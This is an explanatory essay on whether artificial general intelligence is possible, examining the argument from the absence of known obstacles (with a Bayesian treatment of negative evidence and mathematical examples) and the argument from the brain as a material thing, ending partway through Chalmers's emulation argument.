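# Is AGI possible? The arguments from the absence of known obstacles and from the material brain

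## What "AGI is possible" means, and two arguments for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem, planning a journey or learning an unfamiliar job. Narrow AI does one kind of task. A classic chess program cannot see or do algebra, as the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether anyone could build an AGI at all, which is a separate question from when. Two short arguments that it is possible come up repeatedly. The first is that there is no known obstacle to it, and the second is that the human brain is a material object and is generally intelligent. How much either argument establishes depends on what "AGI" and "possible"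 mean, and people who use these arguments often define neither term.

### Intelligence judged by performance

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001. Definitions since then differ mostly in how capable a system must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

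All of these are standards of performance. Burnell and colleagues say explicitly that they look at what a system can accomplish and stay neutral on how it does so. Their proposed test covers ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then see where the system falls in the distribution of human scores. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each one.

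Some researchers reject this approach. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) contrasts it with definitions based on internal process, and argues that a collection of performance tests cannot establish general intelligence because the tests do not all measure one fixed property. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming AGI usually picks the tasks. These are serious problems for judging whether a particular system is already an AGI, but they matter less to whether AGI is possible. A system that could do whatever people do would pass any fair selection of tasks, and someone who defines intelligence by process could admit that such a system is possible while refusing to call it intelligent.

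A performance standard also leaves out consciousness, or at least phenomenal consciousness, the felt experience that puzzles philosophers most. A creature has it if there is "something it is like" to be that creature, in Thomas Nagel's 1974 phrase. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this, as Ned Block did in 1995, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, reflection and the control of action. An AGI would presumably need something close to access consciousness to perform as people do, but that leaves open whether it would also have experiences. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 review of nine accounts of AGI, in which Morris and colleagues concluded that an AGI need not be conscious or sentient.

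People still conflate AGI with machine consciousness. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, quoted by Rapaport (2022) in *Will AI Succeed?*, takes AGI to mean something like true comprehension or a system with "true consciousness or self-awareness", and suspects that we will never achieve it in the strong sense. Doubt about machine consciousness then becomes doubt about AGI. The 2008 blog post *In defense of strong AI* asks whether one could construct "some physical thing that possesses intelligence (or consciousness, or whatever)", so an argument for machine intelligence passes as an argument for machine consciousness, and vice versa. On the performance definition, a proof that no machine can feel pain would not affect whether AGI is possible.

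The word "artificial" needs a limit, since people also produce general intelligence by having children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* limits it to things "made, not grown", which still allows devices other than ordinary computers. Rapaport confines his own case to digital computation but mentions analog, quantum and DNA-based machines as artefacts that might succeed if digital ones failed. He also sees a difficulty with these alternatives, because the more a design relies on its chemistry, the closer it may come to natural cognition.

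### Senses of "possible"

Imagine a train that runs from London to New York in one hour, a distance of roughly 3,500 miles.

In the weakest sense, "AGI is possible" means that the idea of AGI contains no contradiction. Philosophers call this logical possibility, which an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as consistency with the laws of logic. A train that travels nearly twice as fast as light also meets this very low standard, although physics rules it out.

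Physical possibility is a stricter standard. A thing is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, whatever the cost and whether or not anyone could find out how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example of a train travelling at 150 miles per hour. The one-hour Atlantic train is also physically possible, because magnets could in principle carry it through an airless tunnel at 3,500 miles per hour without breaking any law of physics. The hundredth-of-a-second train is not, because it would have to travel faster than light.

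We can then ask whether a particular kind of machine could physically perform the feat. A train on ordinary steel wheels could not make the trip, because its wheels would burst long before reaching the required speed. For AGI, the question is whether a digital computer could be an AGI. If brains use some physical process that no digital computer can reproduce, and if intelligence depends on that process, then AGI might be physically possible but require a different kind of machine.

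The last sense is feasibility, which means that people could achieve the thing with time, knowledge, materials and energy they could obtain. The Atlantic train looks infeasible, or nearly so, because people would have to dig the tunnel, pump it empty and pay for it. The entry *Varieties of Modality*, in the same encyclopedia, distinguishes impossibility due to technological limitations from impossibility due to practical obstacles, and either can make a project infeasible. Anything feasible is physically possible, but a feasible AGI would not necessarily be digital, so the senses do not form a strict order from weakest to strongest.

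People also use "possible" to mean that something is consistent with what they know, which causes confusion because the wording is the same. A passenger who has not seen the timetable can say, "It's possible that this train stops at York," even though the timetable may rule the stop out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility, and Williamson, in *Modal Science*, distinguishes it from objective kinds, including physical and practical possibility. "AGI is possible" can mean that the laws of nature allow AGI, or only that, for all anyone knows, they do.

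### Computability

The Turing machine is a simplified model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Theorists use it to study what digital computers could do in principle. It has a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold a symbol, and a device that reads one square at a time. The device is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table specifies what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing showed that a single universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from its own tape. A laptop is a physical version of the universal machine, but with finite memory.

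A problem is computable if some Turing machine can work out the right answer in every case, given unlimited time and tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, this covers everything a person could work out by rote with pencil, paper and explicit instructions. Most computer scientists accept this as a thesis rather than a theorem, since it equates an informal idea with an exact one. Some well-defined problems are not computable. Turing's own example became known as the halting problem. No single program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

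A problem can be computable but intractable, meaning that solving it would take too much time or memory. A diagram of every possible game of noughts and crosses fits on a sheet of paper, and a player who follows it need never lose. A similar diagram exists mathematically for chess, but Rapaport points out that writing it out would take more space and time than the universe contains, so perfect chess is computable but intractable. Computers still play superb chess using shortcuts that find good moves without guaranteeing the best one. A proof that perfect performance is intractable therefore does not settle how well a machine could perform.

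Saying that thinking is computable is also different from saying that the brain computes. Astronomers can compute the date of an eclipse, although the moon is not calculating anything. Rapaport likewise allows that the brain may not be a computer. He claims only that a computer could produce what the brain's cognitive work produces, perhaps by quite different means.

### Physicalism and dualism

Physicalism is the view that everything about the mind is physical or determined by physical facts. If it is true, an exact physical duplicate of a person, in an exact duplicate of that person's surroundings, would have the same mental life. Physicalists don't have to believe that psychology could be restated in the terms of physics, though some do. Physicalism also doesn't imply that thinking is computable, which is a further claim about what kind of physical process thinking is.

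Dualism is the view that the mind, or some property of it, is not physical. In René Descartes's version, from 1641, mind and body are different substances that somehow interact. Milder versions recognise only one kind of substance but hold that some of its properties, usually conscious experience, are not physical. Rapaport writes that almost no one now believes Descartes's version, but names the philosopher Karl Popper and the neuroscientist John Eccles as exceptions in 1977. Dualism still has defenders in computer science. A post on the blog Computational Complexity, *big bots dont cry* (2025), treats the brain as the computational part of a person and adds a "soul", for want of a better word, which lets people reason about themselves.

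### The two arguments

An obstacle to AGI, which some debaters call a "blocker", is a fact that would make AGI impossible in whichever sense is under discussion. Argument A starts from the premise that no such obstacle is known.

- A1. Nobody knows of an obstacle to AGI.
- A2. If nobody knows of an obstacle to a thing, that thing is possible.
- A3. Therefore AGI is possible.

People who argue this way usually state A1 and leave A2 implicit. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote in a 2018 book that "there is no obstacle in principle to human-level AI intelligence", with the possible exception of phenomenal consciousness. Rapaport uses her words as a motto, and himself writes that there is "no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed". For him, AI succeeds if it shows that all the essential aspects of cognition are computable, or nearly so, and he explicitly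 sets aside physical limits. He also says that he is not quite arguing that AI will succeed. His conclusion, "There is no reason to believe that AI will not succeed", rests on a longer argument about what could count as a reason.

By "in principle", Boden meant that nothing in the nature of minds or computers ruled AGI out. This is consistent with Boden's view that people would probably never manage to build it. In a 2015 lecture, *Human-level AI*, Boden held that AGI was not on the horizon and might never be achieved. In January 2018 the University of Sussex ran a profile under the headline *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* (Bealing, 2018).

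Argument B starts from the brain.

- B1. The human brain is a material thing.
- B2. The human brain is generally intelligent.
- B3. Therefore matter, suitably arranged, suffices for general intelligence.
- B4. If matter suffices for general intelligence in a brain, it can also suffice in an artefact.
- B5. Therefore AGI is possible.

Many who use the argument attach a rider, B6: anyone who denies B5 must believe that intelligence requires something immaterial, such as a soul.

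*In defense of strong AI* goes through most of this in order. It begins with materialism, a near-synonym of physicalism, and dismisses the soul as "a lovely metaphor and a comforting myth". It adds that a reader who disagrees at that point will probably find the rest unconvincing too. It then states the principle that a thing which has happened once is possible. Evolution has already produced nervous systems with the property in question, so the post concludes, "That is our existence proof". An existence proof is an actual example that shows a thing of its kind is possible.

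Boden gave a shorter version of the argument in Oxford University Press's interview *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016). Boden said that AI could probably surpass human intelligence in principle because "there's nothing magical about the mind/brain", which works on scientific principles, still largely unknown, that computers could conceivably simulate. This conclusion is specifically about computers, while the blog post's, at this stage, is about "some physical thing" of any kind. B4 therefore has a general form, about artefacts, and a stronger form, about digital computers. The physicist David Deutsch has tried to derive the stronger form from physics.

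Argument B also gives a positive reason to think AGI is possible, which argument A does not. A1 describes the state of human knowledge and doesn't rely on any existing example of intelligence. B1 and B2 are about an object that exists and can be studied. *A Definition of AGI* describes humans as the only existing example of general intelligence, and argument B starts from that example.

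## When the absence of a known obstacle counts as evidence

Argument A moves from "nobody knows of an obstacle to AGI" to "AGI is possible". Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance, and logic textbooks since John Locke in the seventeenth century have mostly presented it as a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives a standard example: ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The paper compares this with an argument that most people accept, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects.

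Argument A can be worded like the argument about ghosts ("AGI is possible, because nobody has shown that it isn't") or like the argument about the drug ("there is no obstacle to AGI, because nobody has found one"). Both versions make the same claim on the same grounds, so one can't be better reasoning than the other. This suggests that the form of the ghost argument, which goes from a failure to disprove something to the claim that it exists, isn't what makes it weak. *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) likewise attributes the weakness of textbook fallacies to the content of the examples.

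The drug argument is better because a good clinical trial would probably have revealed any side effects, whereas nobody has a comparable test for ghosts. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir also use an example from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who imagines checking whether the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. If the timetable doesn't list Hatfield, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. In their own example, the organiser of a staff picnic reports that a colleague named Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has answered, it means he is coming.

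To test whether people reason this way, researchers asked 72 undergraduates to rate short arguments from 0 to 10. Arguments of the ghost form scored 3.4 on average, but one about whether a book was on a library shelf, based on information missing from the catalogue, scored 6.2. People evidently don't reject the form outright. Whether they are right to accept some of these arguments is a question for probability theory.

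### The Bayesian form

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone has looked for obstacles, that AGI is possible. The probability that an obstacle exists is then 1 − *p*. Let *d* be the probability that people would have found an obstacle by now if there were one. Suppose also that nobody mistakes something harmless for an obstacle.

There are two ways in which people could have found nothing. AGI may be possible, so that there was nothing to find, which has probability *p*. Or there may be an obstacle that everyone has missed, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that AGI is possible as the share of the total that comes from the case where it is possible:

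*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.8, the result is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. If *d* is 0.1, the result is about 0.53. If *d* is zero, the probability stays at 0.5, because people would have found nothing whether or not there was an obstacle.

| Probability before the search | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
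| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that AGI is possible would still think it more likely impossible after a search that had an 80% chance of finding any existing obstacle but found none. Two people who agree on how reliable the search was can therefore still disagree about whether AGI is possible, because they started with different probabilities.

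People sometimes accept false obstacles. Hahn and colleagues use a more general equation that allows for false alarms, such as a trial that makes a safe drug look toxic. If researchers had a 10% chance of wrongly accepting an obstacle to AGI when none existed, the 0.83 would fall to 0.82. The correction grows as false alarms become more likely. If researchers were just as likely to announce an obstacle whether or not one existed, their silence would not be evidence that none existed.

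Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that failing to find evidence for a hypothesis counts against it only if we would be more likely to find that evidence if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited recently, because tracks are more likely if a bear came than if it didn't. It isn't evidence if a friend staying in the cabin covers up any tracks, or if nobody looked outside. When the condition holds, finding nothing always raises the probability that there is nothing to find, but the condition alone doesn't determine by how much.

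Many failed searches are usually stronger evidence of absence than one. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, found that people are more convinced by fifty negative tests than by a single one. If each of fifty independent searches had a 5% chance of finding an obstacle, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would find it. But if all fifty used the same method, and that method couldn't detect that sort of obstacle, the other forty-nine would add nothing. This could happen if fifty mathematicians all lacked the idea needed to find the obstacle.

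### Squaring the circle and other cases

Ancient Greek geometers asked how to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass in a finite number of steps. For more than two thousand years nobody could do it or prove it impossible. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible in 1882. If a circle has a radius of 1, the square must have sides of length √π. A straightedge and compass can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and taking square roots. Any such length is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any such equation, so √π isn't either.

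The construction had been impossible all along. Premise A2, that a thing is possible if nobody knows of an obstacle to it, would have given the wrong answer in every year before 1882. A2 is therefore false as a general rule, and anyone who uses argument A needs a reason to think AGI is a favourable case. The history also shows how small *d* can be even when able people work on a problem for centuries, since Lindemann needed algebra and calculus that the Greeks didn't have.

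Perpetual motion is a physical example. Inventors spent centuries trying to build machines that would deliver energy without consuming any, and physicists established the general law of conservation of energy only in the 1840s. Long before that, many scholars had concluded that no such machine could work. They relied on a second kind of missing evidence, the lack of any success. Simon Stevin used the impossibility of perpetual motion as a premise in mechanics in 1586. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion machines and, in the same resolution, attempts to square the circle. It was right about both, although the energy law was still decades away and no one had yet proved that squaring the circle was impossible.

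In November 2026 AI settled two famous questions about linear programming, with opposite outcomes. Linear programming is the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple weighted sums. A bakery might use it to decide how much bread and cake to make from a fixed supply of flour and oven time. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method was already known to be efficient, but the number of arithmetic steps it takes can grow with the number of digits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm would be efficient however many digits the numbers had. Koh, Natura and colleagues had found one for problems in which each row, or each column, of the table of limits has at most two non-zero entries. They described their result as progress towards the general question, which is ninth on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the twenty-first century. Nobody knew of an obstacle to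 a general algorithm, and OpenAI showed that there was none when it released a strongly polynomial algorithm for every linear program on 24 November.

The other question was about geometry. The plans that respect all the limits form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the best plan lies at a corner. The simplex method, a widely used way of solving these problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges. Warren Hirsch conjectured in the 1950s that the number of steps needed to get from any corner to any other is at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three steps apart. Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in 2010 with a solid that needs about 5% more steps than Hirsch allowed, as the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly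 poly LP!*.

Mathematicians then asked whether a larger limit holds that is still polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. In 2010 the mathematician Gil Kalai ran Polymath3, an open online collaboration that failed to prove or disprove this polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In February 2026 *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* still described it as the central open problem in the area. OpenAI's papers of 24 November disproved it, as Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, and a computer checked the proof.

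On 23 November, nobody knew of an obstacle to either a strongly polynomial algorithm or a polynomial limit on the number of steps. Anyone who applied A2 to both would have been right about the algorithm and wrong about the limit. According to Huiberts, experts disagreed about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and most would not have bet either way. That was sensible, since the smallest solid in OpenAI's construction has about 10 to the power of 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions, and testing examples one at a time would never have found it.

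The disproof also had a limited practical effect. It rules out a polynomial-time simplex method that visits only exact corners, but working programs don't have to visit only exact corners. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a version of the method that slightly shifts the limits runs in polynomial time. So a real obstacle can block one route to a result and leave another open. Someone who claims to have found an obstacle to AGI has to show that it blocks every route.

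### Rapaport's argument from the lack of a proof

Rapaport holds that only a mathematical or logical argument against AI could be fully convincing. He asks whether cognition, including perception, language, reasoning and the rest of mental life, is computable, which is a mathematical question. Writing a program that computes something shows that it is computable. Failing to find such a program doesn't show that it isn't, because that requires a proof that no program could compute it. Turing gave such a proof for the halting problem by showing that a program that solved it would lead to a contradiction.

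Some critics list the difficult things a computer would have to do to converse like a person, show that none of the known methods suffices, and conclude that the job can't be done. Rapaport replies that this conclusion also requires the premise that there can be no other methods, which the critics give no reason to believe. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, physicists could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand the motion of the planets. He considers arguments from human biology too vague, or too tied to how people happen to think, to show that a computer couldn't get the same results by other means. He regards the claim that thought can't come from matter as only an appeal to the mystery of cognition.

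The remaining candidate is a mathematical proof that AGI is impossible. Several people have proposed one, most famously from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but none has won general acceptance. Rapaport therefore concludes that there is no reason to expect AI to fail, though he allows that phenomenal consciousness may be an exception.

Rapaport's conclusion is weaker than "AGI is possible". Someone with a sealed envelope containing a whole number may have no reason to think the number is odd, but also has no reason to think it is even. Rapaport accepts that an undiscovered proof may exist. He says nobody has shown that cognition is fully computable, but recommends the idea as a working hypothesis. His conclusion also does not address physical limits.

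His objection to the critics applies equally to argument A. The critics move from "no known method works" to "no method works", and argument A similarly moves from "no proposed obstacle holds up" to "there is no obstacle". That step needs the further premise that there are no obstacles nobody has thought of. People who cite the lack of a proof as though it settled the matter make this mistake, while Rapaport avoids it by drawing the weaker conclusion.

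Rapaport's demand for a proof also needs qualification, because it is reasonable to be fairly confident of a limit without one, as the French Academy was. But even experts' confidence can be misplaced. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved it, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Such a disproof would support Rapaport's caution about unproved limits, but it wouldn't show that only proof should affect how likely people think a limit is.

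### How likely is it that someone would have found an obstacle?

Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have been looking for reasons why machines can't think, and proposing them, since before Turing's 1950 paper on the subject. Some still believe they have found one, so premise A1 is true only if "known" means "generally accepted". That definition lowers *d*, because someone might find a real obstacle and fail for decades to convince anyone else.

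The value of *d* also depends on the kind of obstacle. If the idea of AGI contained a plain contradiction, philosophers would probably have noticed by now, but a mathematical obstacle could be much harder to find. Rapaport himself gives a reason to think a proof might be out of reach even if cognition is uncomputable. A mathematical proof needs an exact definition, and "cognition" is an informal word. He suggests that critics would first have to pick out some essential part of cognition and define it precisely, and says that nobody has yet done this well enough.

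This is a problem for anyone who uses his argument as evidence that AGI is possible. If nothing but a proof could reveal the obstacle, and nobody could prove anything about a notion this vague, then *d* is zero and the lack of a proof is not evidence. If some parts of cognition can be defined precisely, *d* is above zero, but perhaps not by much so far.

Physical obstacles might be harder still to detect. If brains rely on some process that no computer can reproduce, finding it could require measurements inside living tissue that nobody can yet make. Practical obstacles, such as a need for far more energy or training than people could provide, might appear only once someone had come close to building the machine.

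The overall *d* is the average of the values for the different kinds of obstacle, weighted by how likely each kind seemed at the start. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that AGI is possible, and divides the doubt equally between obstacles that researchers would have found with a probability of 0.8 and obstacles that they could not have found at all. The average *d* is 0.4, and the absence of a known obstacle raises the probability that AGI is possible to about 0.63. Five-sixths of the remaining doubt now concerns undetectable obstacles. More searching with the same methods can remove the other sixth, but it cannot raise the probability above two-thirds.

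There is no agreed way to measure *d* for AGI, and the figures in this example are only illustrations. For mathematical obstacles, *d* has probably begun to rise, since AI now solves problems that people had failed to solve for decades. If systems like these look for a proof that some well-defined part of cognition is uncomputable and don't find one, their failure will be better evidence that no such obstacle exists than the human failures of the last century, but it will still be little evidence about unknown physics.

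### Who has to prove what?

In Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?*, the engineer Eric Holloway complains that this way of arguing puts the burden of proof on one side. Nobody can test every possible program, so a believer in AI can always say that an undiscovered one will do whatever existing programs can't. Holloway calls this the "algorithm of the gaps". He imagines a man who insists that some positive whole number solves the equation 3 + *x* = 1. Mathematicians have tried numbers for years without success, but the man replies that they haven't tried them all.

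In Holloway's story, someone answers such a man by subtracting 3 from both sides and finding that *x* must be −2. Anyone who knows a little algebra can find the obstacle in this equation, so *d* is close to 1. If cognition had an equally simple obstacle, someone would surely have found it. Holloway thinks a direct proof may be available for the mind too, and tries to derive one from the halting problem.

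The complaint is fair against anyone who treats AGI as established until a critic disproves it. One working program would prove that a task is computable, while no number of failed programs would prove that it isn't. This difference affects what would settle the question, but it doesn't entitle either side to win by default. Hahn and colleagues argue that "shifting the burden of proof" is only a label for arguments that are weak for other reasons. The argument for ghosts from a lack of disproof is weak because the available tests are poor and ghosts were unlikely to begin with.

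A fairer calculation would count missing successes as well as missing obstacles. Let *s* be the probability that, if AGI is possible, someone would have built one by now. If people had found no obstacle and built no AGI, the probability that it is possible would be:

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

With *p* at 0.5, *d* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.5, this gives 0.71, where the earlier formula gave 0.83. If *s* and *d* are equal, the failure to find an obstacle and the failure to build an AGI cancel out, and the probability doesn't change. In 1960 *s* was close to zero, because computers were too slow and small for anyone to build an AGI even if the design was simple. The lack of an AGI was therefore hardly evidence against its possibility. As computers improved, *s* grew, and the record of what they can and can't do became more informative.

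### Presuming that things are possible

Some philosophers have thought that we should presume things to be possible. Gottfried Leibniz wrote that "every being ought to be considered possible until its impossibility is proved" (quoted in Adams 1988). He took the idea of a presumption from law, where a court may treat something as true until someone proves otherwise. He needed it for the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone. Leibniz thought the argument showed that God exists if God is possible, and he meant the presumption to supply the missing premise that God is possible.

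But the God of this argument is a necessary being, one that exists in every possible situation or in none. So a situation with God and a situation without God can't both be possible. Nobody has proved either one impossible, so by Leibniz's rule we should presume that both are possible. Since these presumptions contradict each other, the rule gives us no reason to favor either.

AGI is not a necessary being. It could exist in some situations and not in others, so presuming that it is logically possible doesn't raise this problem. Asking whether a digital computer could be an AGI does, because part of that question is mathematical. Given an exactly specified task, either some program performs it or no program can, and whichever is true is necessarily true. Until somebody proves one of them, Leibniz's rule supports both. It would also support both the limit on steps in the polynomial Hirsch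 conjecture and the existence of solids that break that limit.

Other philosophers look for evidence of possibility in what people can imagine. Stephen Yablo's 1993 paper is perhaps the most widely cited in the field, according to *Yablo's "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?"* (2021), an outline of it on a philosophy blog. Yablo argues that we conceive of something when we imagine a situation that we think would make it true. Doing so gives some evidence that the thing is possible, though later discoveries can overturn that evidence. Conceiving of something in this sense takes more than failing to see why it would be impossible. Before November 2026, mathematicians couldn't see why a polynomial limit on steps would be impossible, but they couldn't imagine in any detail how it would come to be true either. Yablo would count such a case as undecided, and it gives no evidence of possibility.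 Argument A offers only a failure to see why AGI would be impossible.

Perhaps AGI passes Yablo's stronger test, since novels and films have long described intelligent machines. Peter van Inwagen's 1998 paper *Modal Epistemology* gives a reason for caution. He accepts that people know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but doubts that they know much about possibilities remote from ordinary life. He compares judging what is possible to judging distances by eye, which works for a nearby tree but fails for the moon. His best-known example is transparent iron. It is easy to picture a clear block and call it iron. To imagine iron that really is transparent, one would have to imagine how its atoms could be arranged to let light through, and under what laws, and almost nobody who pictures the block has done that.

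A film about a talking robot has the same weakness. The audience sees behaviour that an actor or animator produces, but no mechanism that could produce it in a robot. *Moderate Modal Skepticism* defends Yablo against van Inwagen and argues that his account doesn't lead to such wide doubt. Even so, imagining an AGI is better evidence when it includes some account of how the machine would work. The evidence then comes largely from knowledge of brains and computers.

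### Laws that nobody knows

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch proposes a principle that might seem to make all this unnecessary: anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. If there were something people could never achieve however much they knew, he reasons, some regularity in the world would have to explain why, and that regularity would itself be a law of nature. He put part of the idea more briefly in an email interview with the science writer John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, saying there are "no insuperable impediments to the creation of knowledge" except the laws of physics.

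Deutsch's principle concerns all the laws of nature, including any that nobody has discovered. The fact that no known law forbids AGI therefore doesn't establish that no law forbids it. In 1900, for example, no known law forbade a train from crossing the Atlantic in a hundredth of a second, because Newton's mechanics set no limit on speed. Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, rules out such a train because it would have to travel faster than light. Someone who applied Deutsch's principle using only the physics of 1900 would have wrongly concluded that people could build it.

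Knowing the laws is also not enough, because they can have consequences that nobody has worked out. People tried for centuries to square the circle, knowing the rules for straightedge and compass but not that those rules made the task impossible. Premise A1 is only that people know of no law, and no consequence of a law, that rules AGI out. Deutsch's principle requires the stronger claim that no such law or consequence exists, and inferring this from A1 again depends on *d*.

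Even granting that claim, "achievable, given the right knowledge" is weaker than "feasible", since people might never obtain the knowledge. But the claim that no law forbids general intelligence doesn't have to rest on a failed search for such a law, because argument B provides an existence proof.

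## What the existence of an intelligent brain proves

Whatever exists is possible. Van Inwagen does not dispute this, although he doubts that people know much about possibilities far from ordinary life, and the first half of argument B needs no other principle of logic. If the brain is a material thing (B1) and is generally intelligent (B2), this implies that the laws of nature allow at least one arrangement of matter to be generally intelligent (B3). Cartesian dualists would dispute the premises, because they deny that the brain alone produces general intelligence.

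B3 rules out every obstacle that would also apply to brains, including ones that nobody has thought of. No law of nature forbids intelligent matter. General intelligence doesn't need a huge machine or a power station either, since a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. Any supposed proof that no physical system could learn a language from a few years of listening would have to contain a mistake or a false assumption, because children do it. Anyone who proposes an obstacle to AGI therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply to brains.

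The existence of human brains proves only that what brains actually do is possible. One person can learn surgery, law or musical composition, but nobody has mastered every profession, so the proof doesn't cover a definition of AGI that requires expert skill in all of them. Brains also work inside bodies, after years of upbringing among other people. An artificial brain might need something equivalent, which would make it harder to build but not impossible.

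### Three readings of "artificial"

In the first case, people assemble or grow a brain. The argument then needs the extra premise that people, or machines they make, could arrange matter in the right way. The laws of nature allow both the arrangement and a route to it, since embryos grow brains starting from a single cell. This is nearly enough to show that making a brain is physically possible. Feasibility is much harder to establish, because an adult brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and perhaps a hundred trillion connections, and placing them one by one is far beyond any known technique.

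The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact physical copy of himself. He argued that the copy would have no thoughts, because it lacked the history that gives thoughts their meaning. But he also supposed that it would behave just as he did, so it would still be intelligent if intelligence is judged by performance.

Many people would not call a grown brain artificial intelligence. Carl Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, requires AI to come from "a computer, not the bedroom or a test tube". Under that definition, the easiest version of argument B proves nothing about AI.

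A program that simulates an intelligent brain would be AGI by almost any definition. The extra premise in this case is that a digital computer could reproduce the brain's behaviour closely enough, which depends on whether the relevant physics is computable and how much detail the simulation needs.

The last possibility is a machine that neither copies nor simulates a brain. The argument for it assumes that general intelligence doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human brains. A single example, the human brain, can't establish that, but other animals provide some evidence. Corvids and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, yet perform about as well as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh around 400 grams. Birds also lack the neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain that neuroanatomists once thought necessary for advanced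 thinking.

Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how biologists compared bird and mammal brains. Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked developing brain cells in embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The mature circuits of the birds and mammals looked much alike, but they had formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions. A second team found that similar circuits in birds and mammals consisted of different types of nerve cell. So evolution can build similar circuits from different types of cell. But they were all nerve cells, and no bird has human-level intelligence, so the finding is only a small step towards showing that silicon could produce it.

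### Chalmers's argument from emulation

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out two arguments that go further than B5. They conclude that people will build AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His argument from emulation runs:

- E1. The human brain is a machine.
- E2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
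- E3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
- E4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers names disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or a worldwide ban would qualify. He doesn't count everything that might prevent AI, because the conclusion would then be almost trivially true. If people lacked the ability to create AI, E2 would be false. He admits that the distinction is blurry, and that a shortage of resources might count as either a defeater or a lack of ability.

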